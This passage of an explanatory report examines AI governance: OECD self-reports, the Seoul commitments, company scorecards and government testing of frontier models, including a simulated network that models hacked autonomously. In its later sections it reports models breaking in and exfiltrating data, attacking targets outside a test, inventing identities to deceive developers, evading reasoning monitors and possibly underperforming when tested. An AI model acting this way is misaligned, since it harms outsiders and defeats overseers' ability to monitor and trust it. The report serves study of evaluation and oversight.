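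The researchers partly blamed the OECD. Many of its questions take the form "Does your organization do X?", which a company can answer without explaining how, how often or how well it does X. For instance, companies confirmed that they had policies on privacy but said little about what was in them.

Some large developers of foundation models mainly linked to documents they had already published, although they have the most critics and the staff to answer in detail. Smaller organisations tended to write out their answers, often because they had no such documents. About a third of all the reports relied heavily on links.

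The survey is the weakest part of the study. The researchers recruited people through LinkedIn, mailing lists and Slack channels, so those who responded were probably more interested in AI governance than most. Even so, about half had heard of the framework but did not know it in detail. Awareness in the wider industry is presumably lower. The researchers also asked organisations that had reported whether doing so had encouraged changes to their policies. This may be the most important question about any self-report, but Bogen and colleagues do not give the number who said yes.

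Google, Microsoft and Amazon, which had all submitted reports, donate to Brookings, and one of the study's authors had moved to Amazon by the time it was published. Brookings discloses both facts. The study's criticism of large developers suggests that the donations did not soften its findings much, though its recommendations are favorable to the framework.

### The dispute over ranking

Researchers at the University of Tokyo interviewed 11 of the first 19 organisations to report, then held a meeting with a wider group. (The OECD blog post about this is also called *The HAIP Reporting Framework*.) Most of the 11 were Japanese companies, and four were American. According to Bogen and colleagues, the organisations had various motives for taking part and were torn between a flexible form and a standardised one. The researchers' proposal to rank or score the reports met with objections.

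Bogen and colleagues think that some companies may resist comparison to avoid an unflattering score. They also see a drawback for companies in avoiding comparison, since a firm with excellent testing gains little from reporting if readers cannot distinguish it from one with mediocre testing.

But there are good reasons not to rank these reports. Thirteen of the first 24 organisations described practices across the whole company, ten combined these with details of specific models, and one focused on its models. Some wrote as developers and others as users of other companies' systems. Scoring them would mean judging a telephone company's account of its ethics committee and OpenAI's account of its model testing on the same scale.

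A ranking would also reward dishonesty as long as nobody verifies the reports. Suppose one company admits that it red-teamed only three of its five releases last year, while another falsely claims to have red-teamed all five. The second would rank higher, and after a year or two the first company's lawyers would advise it to report more vaguely.

A more promising idea is to score how checkable an answer is and leave aside how impressive it sounds. Compare two answers from an imaginary developer:

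- "We conduct rigorous red-teaming with internal and external experts before major releases."
- "From 3 to 14 March, six testers from an outside firm spent 400 hours attacking version 4.2, without access to its image functions. They reported eleven serious weaknesses. We repaired nine before release and accepted two."

The first answer would be hard to disprove. The second contains half a dozen statements that one of the testers could contradict, so a company that invents them takes a real risk. The second answer also reveals nothing that would help an attacker. Bogen and colleagues recommend that the OECD publish short examples of good reporting, and an answer like the second would be a sensible model. Scores of this kind would favour companies with something specific to report, although a determined liar could still do well.

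### The second round

The OECD adopted some of the advice from the first round. Version 2.0 distinguishes between organisations that develop models, those that build applications and those that only use them, and recommends questions for each. *Inside AI risk management* explains that combining boxes with free text lets readers count how many organisations report a practice and then see how they put it into effect. The companies also helped design the framework. IT Brief Australia reports that Microsoft belonged to the informal task force that developed version 2.0. Their involvement probably made the questions easier to answer, and may also have kept some awkward ones out.

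Bogen and colleagues recommended that companies state which parts of their reports an independent party had audited, when, and with what findings, but no question in version 2.0 covers this. They also recommended including more numbers. Most questions now have a field for "Tools used / Metrics used", but it is only for the names of the metrics, so a company can enter "attack success rate" without disclosing the rate.

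The 31 reports submitted between June and September 2026 came from 16 organisations that had reported before and 15 newcomers. Nine of the newcomers are French, among them RATP, which runs the Paris metro. France held the G7 presidency that year, and no French organisation had reported in 2025, so political encouragement seems to work. The OECD had added four more reports to its list by late November.

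According to the OECD, more than 50 organisations had pledged to report under the new version when it launched in May. Six months later, only about 20 had done so. Amazon and the French developer Mistral AI were among those that had not. Meta and xAI, which both develop large models, have never reported. The OECD originally asked for reports by 1 September for its next analysis, but has since moved the date to 15 January 2027.

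So far the most detailed results concern AI agents. The OECD's *Governing agentic AI* (2026) found that 26 of the 31 organisations build or use them. The number that describe how they deal with the risks falls as the practice becomes more specific:

| Organisations with AI agents | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All | 26 | 100% |
| Report specific practices for identifying the risks of agents | 20 | 77% |
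| Describe how agents fit into their risk management over a system's life | 16 | 62% |
| Assess the whole system, including tools, data and connections | 8 | 31% |

The last row matters most for red-teaming, because a company that assesses only the language model can miss flaws like the one in the retailer's refund tool. Some of the other 18 organisations may assess whole systems without reporting it. One micro-enterprise reports examining what each of its AI tools can access and what the tool could do without a human, so the practice evidently does not require a large department.

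The figure of 77 per cent also needs care, because it is the share of organisations that *report* such practices, and version 2.0 has a box for reporting them. Organisations are supposed to add details, but ticking the box is easy, and the same tick can mean a weekly exercise or a single meeting. A tick in the box for independent third-party red-teaming is also ambiguous, because the OECD, like the G7, does not define "independent".

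The follow-up question about AI safety institutes is better because the answer is easier to check. If a company reports that a government institute took part in its red-teaming, the institute could easily confirm or deny it. Few other claims in the questionnaire can be checked with a specific outsider.

### What self-reports are good for

Filling in the form may help a company even if no outsider reads the result, because somebody has to find out who approves a release, who may stop one, and what happens to a tester's findings. The answers may be spread across departments in a large company, and a small company may not have considered the questions at all. Bogen and colleagues describe the process as a way to clarify responsibilities, find gaps and bring scattered policies together. Question 2A is a useful prompt for a firm that has never written down how it decides on a release.

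How much of this happens depends on how seriously the organisation takes the exercise. The OECD estimates that the questionnaire takes three to four hours, depending on how easy the information is to find. That is short enough not to deter a small firm, but also short enough for one person in the policy department to complete the form from existing documents without talking to any testers.

Peer learning is the other main benefit. A start-up can read how Microsoft divides red-teaming between product teams and a central group, and copy the parts that suit it. It hardly matters for this purpose that nobody has verified the account, because a practice can be worth copying even if Microsoft does not always follow it. Business customers can also use the reports, if only to prepare questions for a supplier. Salesforce, which has reported in both rounds, sees a commercial advantage in this, as shown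 by the title of a post on the OECD's blog, *HAIP is transforming transparency from a compliance burden to a competitive advantage*.

Bogen and colleagues want governments and large buyers to favour organisations that submit meaningful reports when awarding contracts or funding. This would encourage more organisations to report, perhaps including some that pledged to do so and never did. It would also create a financial incentive to exaggerate, so it would be wise only if someone first began checking the reports' contents. A buyer could do part of the checking itself by asking the winning bidder for the red-team report behind its answer.

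A published answer is also a dated statement that others can later cite against the company. In April 2025, for example, Anthropic wrote that its public documents included the results of its red-teaming, which anyone could check by opening the system card. Reports are most useful for this when they are current, and annual reports often are not. Anthropic's second report is for the second quarter of 2026. The OECD published it on 2 October, five days before the company told the police in Philadelphia about the false tip its model had sent in July. Under its rules, the OECD may ask an organisation for a further submission between annual reports, and the tip would have been a good reason to ask. By late November, the OECD's public list showed no such submission from Anthropic.

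## Checks by outsiders from public documents: the Seoul commitments

Outsiders such as journalists, campaigners and researchers can compare what a company has promised with what it has published, without waiting for the OECD to question the company. They have done this with the Frontier AI Safety Commitments (the Seoul commitments), which sixteen AI companies made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and with the promises that companies made to the White House in 2023.

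### What the companies promised in Seoul

The British and South Korean governments co-hosted the summit. The first signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI, along with companies from France, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and China. In February 2025, more companies joined the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). MLex (2025) identifies them as the chip maker Nvidia, the start-up Magic and the Chinese developers MiniMax and 01.ai, which brought the total to twenty.

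The commitments apply to "frontier AI", meaning general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones. In the text reproduced by AGORA (2024), an online archive of AI policy documents, the companies promise to follow current best practices. The first practice listed is "internal and external red-teaming" for "severe and novel threats". This is firmer than the Hiroshima code, which mentions red-teaming only as an example of a method. It is also narrower, since an assistant that treats customers with foreign names worse is unlikely to count as a novel threat. The commitments do not mention traceability of datasets, processes or decisions.

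Of the eight numbered clauses that follow, these five matter most to outsiders:

- Clause I: companies assess a model's risks before deploying it, and "should" consider the results of outside evaluations "as appropriate".
- Clause II: they set thresholds, the levels at which they would consider a severe risk intolerable unless they could reduce it.
- Clause IV: "in the extreme", they do not develop or deploy a model at all if they cannot keep its risks below the thresholds.
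- Clause VII: they are open about how they carry out these promises, unless this would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit for society.
- Clause VIII: they explain how outsiders such as governments take part in assessing the risks, "if at all".

A developer might decide, for example, that none of its models may help an untrained person make a nerve agent. The same developer would also test its models against this threshold and judge whether its safeguards were good enough.

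The companies and governments created no body to check compliance with the Seoul commitments and agreed on no penalties for breaking them. Computer Weekly asked the British technology ministry whether voluntary commitments were enough, and the ministry answered that the agreements "speak for themselves" (*AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*, 2024).

Even so, one promise is easy to check. Each company agreed to publish a safety framework, a document on how it will measure and limit severe risks, by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. Ten months later, METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve companies that had published one. METR's running list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, names six signatories without a framework, including Mistral AI and the Chinese developer Zhipu, now called Z.ai. Neither of these two had published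 one by June 2026.

### What New Delhi added

The Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes a shift in the summits' focus from the existential risks of frontier AI, at Bletchley Park in 2023, to the practical effects of AI, at New Delhi in February 2026. India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) lists 90 countries, the European Union and a UN agency as supporters of the New Delhi declaration. In it, they recognised the importance of security and of "industry-led voluntary measures", but did not ask anyone to carry out red-teaming or other testing.

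Companies also made a separate set of pledges, the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. According to Fortune (2026), they agreed to publish anonymised findings on how people use their systems and to strengthen testing for languages and cultures that developers have neglected. The Asia Group's *The Big Picture* lists Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and several Indian developers among the participants.

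Better testing in Hindi or Tamil could make a chatbot safer as well as more useful, because a request that it refuses in English may succeed in another language. But neither account reports any new promise from the companies about dangerous capabilities, thresholds or outside testers, so the Seoul text remains the one to hold them to on those subjects.

### The missing report on Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, on 25 March 2025. It called the release "experimental" but within days opened it to hundreds of millions of free users, according to TIME. Google did not publish a model card, its name for a system card. On 3 April Tulsee Doshi, Gemini's head of product, said that Google had run safety tests and would publish the card when the model left the experimental stage.

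| Date in 2025 | Event | What the public learned about outside testing |
|---|---|---|
| 25 March | Release | Nothing |
| 9 April | Fortune asks whether British or American government testers had the model | Nothing, as Google does not answer the question |
| 16 April | First model card, with a brief section on safety | Nothing |
| 28 April | Longer card of 17 pages | Unnamed "third-party external testers" took part |
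| 29 August | Open letter from parliamentarians, and Google's reply | Three testers' names, and that the UK's AI Security Institute received the model only after its release |

The second card was an improvement. It described specific evaluations and concluded that the model had become significantly better in areas such as hacking, but was not yet dangerous. However, it came out 34 days after the model's release, so people had already had a month in which they could try to misuse the model.

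In the open letter, which the activist group PauseAI organised, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of a "failure to honour" its Seoul commitments. Nolan (2025) reports in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* that they wanted Google to count a model as deployed once the public can use it, to publish safety reports on a fixed timetable, and to name every outside tester with the dates of the tests. A Google DeepMind spokesperson replied that the company was fulfilling its commitments and that its models undergo "rigorous safety checks, including by UK AISI". For Gemini 2.5 Pro, that was true only in the sense that UK AISI received the model after the public did, as Google separately told TIME.

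Whether Google broke its commitments depends on the clause. PauseAI's *Google’s violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments* accuses the company of violating the "spirit" of clause I, because its first safety report came late and did not mention external testing. The wording of the clause favours Google, because it requires an assessment before deployment, which Google said it had made, but not a published report. It also leaves outside evaluations to the company's judgement. Google did not have to involve the British institute in particular, since the Seoul text defines a company's home government by where it is headquartered, and Google is headquartered in the United States.

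Google's defence in April relied on the word "experimental", which does not appear in the Seoul text. The signatories promised in clause VII to be open about their testing, but they set no date for doing so and did not define deployment, so Google could argue that its duty to publish had not yet begun. That reading is strained, because a model that hundreds of millions of people can use is deployed in any ordinary sense of the word.

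PauseAI has a much better case on clause VIII, under which companies explain whether and how governments take part in assessing risks. Journalists asked Google about this in early April, and it gave no clear answer until late August. The exception for commercial secrets is in clause VII, so it does not obviously excuse the delay. Google could still have argued that clause VIII calls for a general description of its methods, not an answer for each model, and there is nobody to rule on that.

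In Fortune (2025), Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology argued that Google had also promised such reports under both the White House commitments and the Hiroshima code. However, the code only recommends such reports and sets no deadline for them.

Other companies also delayed safety reports or did not publish them. TIME notes that OpenAI published the report on its Deep Research tool 22 days after launch, the same delay as for Google's first card, and that xAI had published none for Grok 4 by late August. OpenAI declined to publish one for GPT-4.1, saying it was "not a frontier model". This has some basis in the Seoul text, because OpenAI's own reasoning models did better than GPT-4.1 on many benchmarks. PauseAI's British director said that the group had concentrated on Google because the company's AI laboratory is in London. A complaint about one company can expose a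 single lapse, but finding out whether Google does worse than its competitors requires putting the same questions to all of them.

### Grading companies on their White House promises

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored the 16 companies that had signed the American commitments. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, using the White House's own words where they could. For each question, they searched each company's published documents up to 31 December 2024, by hand and with an AI search tool, and gave the company a point only if they found enough evidence. They ignored leaks, news reports and outside analyses, so that each company controlled its own score.

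Two of the four researchers scored all 480 combinations separately and agreed on 363 (about 76 per cent). All four then settled the rest by discussion. Two people answering at random, with the same share of yeses as the final scores, would agree about half the time, so the scorers were only about halfway between guessing and full agreement. The researchers partly blame the vague wording of the commitments. It is hard to decide, for instance, what a company must do to "protect children".

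The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI came first with 83 per cent, followed by Anthropic (80), Google (77) and Microsoft (73), while Apple, which had signed a year later than the first group, came last with 13. On red-teaming the average was only 35 per cent:

| Question | Companies that earned the point, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Does the company red-team its models internally? | 7 |
| Does it use external red-teamers? | 8 |
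| Does the red-teaming cover all the risks on the White House list? | 2 |

Anthropic and OpenAI earned all three points. Adobe, Apple, IBM, Inflection, Palantir and Salesforce earned none.

A company can score zero here even if it has done some red-teaming. Adobe reported internal red-teaming of Firefly, its image generator, but Wang and colleagues gave it no point because they could not tell which risks the testers had looked at. They found "no relevant evidence" of external red-teaming at Amazon, but this appears to conflict with their explanation of another zero, where they note that Amazon reports using both internal and external red-teaming without giving the results.

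The total score can also be misleading. Red-teaming accounts for three of the 30 points and publishing the results for one more, so a company that had never red-teamed could still score 87 per cent. Companies that make no images or audio received full marks for watermarking them. Anthropic earned four of its 24 points this way, and would score 77 per cent on the 26 questions that applied to it.

Readers can find such problems, and even plain mistakes, because Wang and colleagues published a justification for every score. For example, the introduction gives an average of 17 per cent for protecting model weights and lists Palantir among the companies with zero, but in the detailed scores Palantir has full marks and the average is 23 per cent. Palantir's three points account for the whole difference. The error hardly matters for red-teaming, but it is a reason to check a company's individual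 scores before quoting its total.

### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) relies on expert judgement instead of yes-or-no questions. The institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, publishes the index twice a year. For the summer edition, it collected evidence on nine companies until 3 June 2026, grouped under 37 indicators in six areas. It used news reports as well as company documents, and sent each company a 35-question survey. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai replied.

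Seven outside experts then graded the companies from A to F, each in the areas they knew best. Each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the experts' grades for each area and then averaged those results across areas.

Testing comes under "risk assessment", whose six indicators include tests for dangerous capabilities, testing by outsiders before release, and independent review of the company's own evaluations.

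| Company | Risk assessment | Overall |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | C+ | C |
| Meta | D+ | D+ |
| xAI | D− | F |
| Alibaba Cloud, Z.ai | F | D− |
| DeepSeek, Mistral | F | F |

Wang and colleagues gave Anthropic and OpenAI full marks for red-teaming, but the two companies get only a C+ here. The two sets of evidence are seventeen months apart, but the grades probably differ mainly because the standards did. Wang and colleagues checked whether a company had documented its red-teaming, while the institute's experts judged how good its testing was. One expert complained that developers define dangerous capabilities too narrowly and do not explain how they choose which risks to test.

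The experts found that "almost no company" obtains a truly independent review of its safety evaluations. One noted that Google DeepMind had "no formal audit" and that Anthropic had no independent audit, although its safety framework commits it to third-party audits. Some companies let outsiders test their models, but Google DeepMind and OpenAI offer to pay testers, and others disclose little about whether testers may publish what they find. Payment need not corrupt a test, since companies also pay their financial auditors. It matters more who controls the method and the findings, which outsiders often cannot tell.

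Only OpenAI explained how outside testing relates to its own use of a model. It said that outsiders finished testing only after its staff had used the model widely for some time. The experts rightly treated this as a weakness, but they knew of it only because OpenAI disclosed it, and the eight other companies may do the same or worse.

The institute keeps the individual grades confidential, so readers cannot tell whether the experts agreed on a C+ or the C+ is the average of a B+ and a D+. Some indicators also have little to do with safety practice. Companies can gain credit for answering the institute's survey, reporting to the OECD, and endorsing a 2025 call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. A company could reject that call and still test its models carefully. But these indicators belong to "information sharing" and do not affect the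 grades for risk assessment.

### What silence and good documents can hide

Both scorecards mostly measure what companies disclose. Suppose one developer follows 27 of 30 recommended practices but has published evidence of only 12, while another follows 18 and has published evidence of all 18. The first scores 40 per cent and the second 60, although the first follows more of the practices. If companies' documents are honest and the graders read them correctly, a score is the minimum share of practices a company follows. The true share may be much higher, and the gap may differ between companies.

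Microsoft received no point for external red-teaming, but in 2025 it told the OECD that outsiders test its models for certain dangerous capabilities. That report appeared after Wang and colleagues had stopped collecting evidence, so Microsoft might have gained a point without changing its testing.

Wang and colleagues accept that companies may keep promises in private. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required them to publish anything, and a company may have good reasons not to describe how it guards its model weights. But the researchers argue that the public may expect evidence because the companies made their promises in public and say they favour transparency. They also think companies could disclose more without harming themselves, as some already do. This argument is persuasive where a company promised to publish something, because publishing nothing breaks that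 promise. If a company promised only to red-team, a lack of published evidence doesn't show whether it did so, and "no evidence found" would be a fairer entry than zero.

Chinese companies are also hard to judge from public documents. The Future of Life Institute explains that they deal mainly with regulators and make fewer voluntary promises, so a missing document may be weaker evidence about their conduct. The institute therefore gave the experts a summary of Chinese law. But it found no binding national rules in China on the most extreme risks, so the experts had little reason to assume that DeepSeek was testing for them privately.

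Some companies have argued that they deserve more credit. Meta claimed to have kept its promise to share information with governments and other companies by publishing material about its models. Wang and colleagues gave it credit for public reporting but counted only non-public information as sharing. The White House had not spelled out that distinction, so the graders were stricter with Meta than they had to be, though it earned some points for sharing because it belongs to an industry forum. Salesforce pointed to its bug bounty, a scheme that pays outsiders for reporting security flaws, but had not stated that the scheme covered its AI systems. The graders were right to insist on such a statement, which Salesforce could add to its website in one sentence.

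A well-written report may still be wrong, even if it is honest. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it cannot verify companies' claims and has to assume that official reports are true. Anthropic received the best overall grade in July 2026, a month before it discovered the January break-in by one of its models. No reader of its documents could have known about the break-in.

Evidence from outside a company can make an assessment slightly more accurate than one based on the company's documents alone. Meta's policy on whistleblowers looked reasonable on paper, but the experts marked the company down because it had enforced an agreement that forbade a critic to disparage it. Under their rules, Wang and colleagues would have had to ignore such evidence. Their method is fairer in that every company knows what counts, but it is also easier for a company to satisfy with words alone.

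Outsiders can reach much firmer conclusions by comparing two public texts. In Seoul, the companies stated that it should be possible to assess whether a model has crossed a threshold, but the institute's experts found that few thresholds in the safety frameworks are numerical. When Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.7, it found it hard to be confident whether the model had crossed the threshold for help with known chemical and biological weapons. It prudently applied the stricter safeguards, but an outsider could hardly have applied the threshold better.

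In clause IV, companies promise not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they cannot control, with no exception for competition. Yet according to the institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped their pledges to pause unilaterally, and some now make a pause depend on what their competitors do. Anyone can check this by comparing the old and new frameworks with the Seoul text. The companies could answer that the same text allows their approaches to "evolve", as long as they publish their reasons.

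## Testing by government institutes before and after release

A government institute can attack a company's model to learn how it responds, which the company's documents cannot show, but only if the company provides the model. In Britain, the AI Security Institute does this testing. Its American counterpart, a small unit of the Commerce Department, was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) at the start of 2026 and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

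### How a test comes about

The American centre has testing agreements with at least five developers. The first two, with Anthropic and OpenAI, date from August 2024, and the centre has since renegotiated them to fit the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*. The other three followed on 5 May 2026. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* describes what they allow. (NIST is the standards agency that houses the centre.)

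Under the agreements, the centre can test a model before and after release and do research with the developer. By May it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Developers "frequently" supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards. Experts from other parts of government may take part, and the testing can happen in classified settings. NIST wants the results to inform the government and encourage "voluntary product improvements", but mentions no right to stop a release.

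How much an institute can find out depends on what the company gives it:

| Access | What testers can learn | What they cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary use | How well the safeguards hold up against a customer | What the model could do without them |
| Safeguards removed | What the model is able to do | Whether a customer could get it to do so |
| Internal documents | Where the data came from, who approved the release | Whether the model behaves as the documents describe |

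The last row matters most for traceability. NIST refers to "information-sharing" in general but does not mention training logs or the minutes of release meetings.

President Trump issued the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026) on 2 June. It asks companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess their most advanced models before release, according to Cameron's *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance* (2026). The National Security Agency (NSA), which specialises in codes and electronic spying, administers classified benchmarks for these assessments, according to *Trump’s AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) by the law firm Ropes & Gray. But the order creates no power to block a model. *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses*, by the law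 firm Alston & Bird, notes that the president expressly disclaimed any authority to require licences or clearance.

The details are in a framework that the White House finalised in August but had not published by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. It was still secret a month later. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, asks which models the framework covers and whether it prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. Four weeks after his article appeared, the British institute was testing an unreleased OpenAI model, which partly answers his second question.

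Conner's full title refers to a "de facto" licensing system, and Ropes & Gray writes of "mandatory implications". These descriptions are reasonable, because a company that sells to the government or hopes for lenient rules may not feel free to refuse a request from the White House. But this pressure works only as long as the White House cares about testing, and it doesn't necessarily push a company to fix a model after handing it over.

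Less is publicly known about the British terms. The government signed memoranda of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2025, but these set out broad cooperation and have no legal force. The institute isn't a regulator and depends on companies to supply their unreleased models. The public learns what access it gets, and for how long, only when somebody reports on a particular test.

The institute tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November 2026, with the safeguards against hacking switched off. OpenAI published the model's system card on 17 November, around the time of the launch, and the institute published its results on 1 December. OpenAI therefore had only about four days between the end of the test and the launch to act on a bad result, although the institute may have shared findings during the test. Google gave the same institute Gemini 2.5 Pro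 only after its public release, yet both companies could truthfully report that a government had tested their model.

### The simulated company network

The November test took place in a *cyber range*, a simulated computer network that a model has to break into by itself. The model must plan the attack, carry out many steps in the right order and recover when one fails. The British AI Security Institute named this range Zero Energy and describes it in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

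The range imitates the office network of an invented company that does sensitive commercial research. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the institute built it with the security firm SpecterOps, and that the National Cyber Security Centre, the British government's cybersecurity agency, reviewed the design. The range took five months to design, build and secure.

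The institute deliberately left a weak route for models to find in its earlier ranges. One of these ranges, The Last Ones, is a 32-step attack on a small and poorly defended company. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, in April 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second, succeeding in two of ten attempts, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. Zero Energy has stronger defences and no planted route, so a model has to find one that the designers did not know about.

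The institute tried three OpenAI models on it:

| Model | Runs in which it succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

A fault in the institute's equipment cut short a twelfth run of GPT-6 Astra. No human helped the models in any run. The institute had expected the range to stay difficult for much longer, but both Astra models solved it at the first opportunity. The institute was also struck that the models formed hypotheses, tested them and built their own tools, which it had not seen in its ranges before.

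Many headlines cited the fastest run, which took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Some reports compared those five hours with the five months it took to build the test, but as Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out, that compares building a test with passing it. Nobody has published how long a team of human attackers would need.

### What the result supports

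Twelve successes in twelve runs are strong evidence of an ability. A model that succeeded 78 per cent of the time would succeed in all twelve only about once in twenty tries (0.78^12 ≈ 0.05), so at the usual 95 per cent confidence level the true rate under these conditions is at least about 78 per cent. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures, like those of a red team, are weaker evidence. The institute acknowledges that this model might have succeeded with more time, different prompting or more *tokens*, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes. The AI Security Institute found that models kept getting further on The Last Ones as it raised their token budget, up to its limit of 100 million.

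Outsiders can also use the result to check one of OpenAI's own claims. OpenAI rates both Astra models "Critical" for cybersecurity, the highest level in its safety framework, and GPT-5.6 Sol one level lower. OpenAI defines a model as Critical if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems, or devise and carry out a new attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal. The institute considers its result support for the Critical rating. The result fits the second criterion well but is not very relevant to the first, since Zero Energy is only one network and not a real one.

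The description of the range as "hardened" is debatable. It had automated defences but no security staff to notice intruders and lock them out. It was also smaller than most company networks and had no cloud systems or real users, so the models had less to search but also fewer employee mistakes to exploit.

When setting up the range, the institute also accidentally gave the models more access to internal systems than it intended, as if an attacker had already gained a foothold. The models had no passwords, but the test mainly measured how well they could move through a network once inside. The institute disclosed the error, and the next version of the test will measure breaking in and moving around separately. If all three models had the same extra access, the comparison between them is still fair.

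The hacking tests don't measure how likely a company is to fall victim to someone with an ordinary ChatGPT account. The institute had switched off the safeguards that would normally make the model refuse, and OpenAI launched the model with tighter ones for high-risk requests, according to Thesis9. Finding out how much the safeguards help requires attacking them, which the institute did for GPT-5.5 in a separate exercise.

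However, the institute calls its results "a floor, not a ceiling". A better prompt or a larger budget might reveal abilities that it missed, and attackers have longer than four days to look for them. *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap* (Tiedrich, 2026) cites the International AI Safety Report's finding that current tests often fail to predict real-world performance. For Zero Energy, the error could go in either direction, because real defenders would make the attack harder, but a real company's old software and forgotten accounts could make it easier.

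An outsider also cannot tell whether the model underneath the new safeguards is still the version that the institute tested.

### Simulations, and models that recognise them

The models had no internet access during the Zero Energy test. The institute had good reason for this precaution, because a model had affected real people and organisations during the exercise that summer. CyberScoop reports that the institute noticed unusual data transfers leaving its systems on 28 July, and that both OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 were involved. OpenAI rightly stresses that the safeguards on its models had been reduced for such tests, but removing safeguards is normal in government testing, so the test environment has to be secure without them.

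The AI Security Institute has since tested whether GPT-6 Astra would attack outsiders when its only instruction was to complete a hacking exercise. It ran the tests before the model's release, in an environment where other language models simulated everything, including the computers and the people. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that the model attacked targets outside the exercise more often than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5 did. In some runs, it invented identities to deceive software developers.

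This tested what a model chooses to do, while Zero Energy tested what it can do. The difference matters if a model can recognise a test. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra (November 2026) records more signs that the model knew it was being evaluated and, in some tests, more success at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, quotes the findings in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card*.

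Whether the model recognises the test hardly affects the Zero Energy result, because a model that breaks into a network has shown that it can. Recognition does weaken a reassuring result, since a model that knows it is being tested might deliberately underperform, or behave well only because somebody is watching.

Recognizing a test can also make a model look worse. If GPT-6 Astra noticed that another language model was inventing the "developers" it was writing to, it may have treated the exercise as a game and done things it would not do to real people. That possibility is not very reassuring, because in Anthropic's incidents that summer, models did real damage while their instructions described a simulation.

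An institute could learn more by comparing a model's behaviour in tests with its behaviour in everyday use. Only the developer has records of everyday use, so the institute would need access to the developer's internal logs as well as to the model.

### One model, several teams

A government that wants to rely on another country's tests instead of repeating them needs to know whether two institutes that test the same model get the same result. This is one reason the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science runs joint exercises. The network dates from November 2024 and was previously called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, as the AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* explains. Britain coordinates it, according to Digital Watch's *Global network strengthens AI measurement and evaluation*.

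In the first exercise, in November 2024, experts from the United States, Britain and Singapore tested Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model that anyone can download. They assessed its academic knowledge, its command of several languages, and whether it invented facts that were not in a text it was given. The teams documented their methods so they could discuss how differences in method affected the results. They also ran the tests on two software platforms, Moonshot and Inspect. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes drew its lessons from the testing process rather than the scores.

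Singapore, Japan and Britain led the second exercise. Its first report is *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Teams tested two downloadable models in ten languages, including English, Mandarin, Farsi, Kiswahili and Telugu. They used translated prompts about crime, privacy and intellectual property, along with attempts to get around the safeguards. How well the safeguards held varied with the language and the type of harm. A language model judged the answers, but its judgments did not always match those of human reviewers and were more reliable in some languages than in others.

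The second finding causes more difficulty when comparing reports. Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 10 per cent of requests in both English and Telugu, and the automated judge detects 90 per cent of the harmful answers in English but only 50 per cent in Telugu. If it raises no false alarms, the reported rates will be 9 per cent in English and 5 per cent in Telugu. The model will look safer in Telugu because the judge misses more of the harmful answers in that language.

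The third exercise, from July 2025, dealt with AI agents. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) lists its subjects as leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity. The EU's AI Office was one of three members that ran the cybersecurity tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). Agents are harder to compare than chatbots because a single difference in a tool's reply early in a task can make two runs of the same model diverge.

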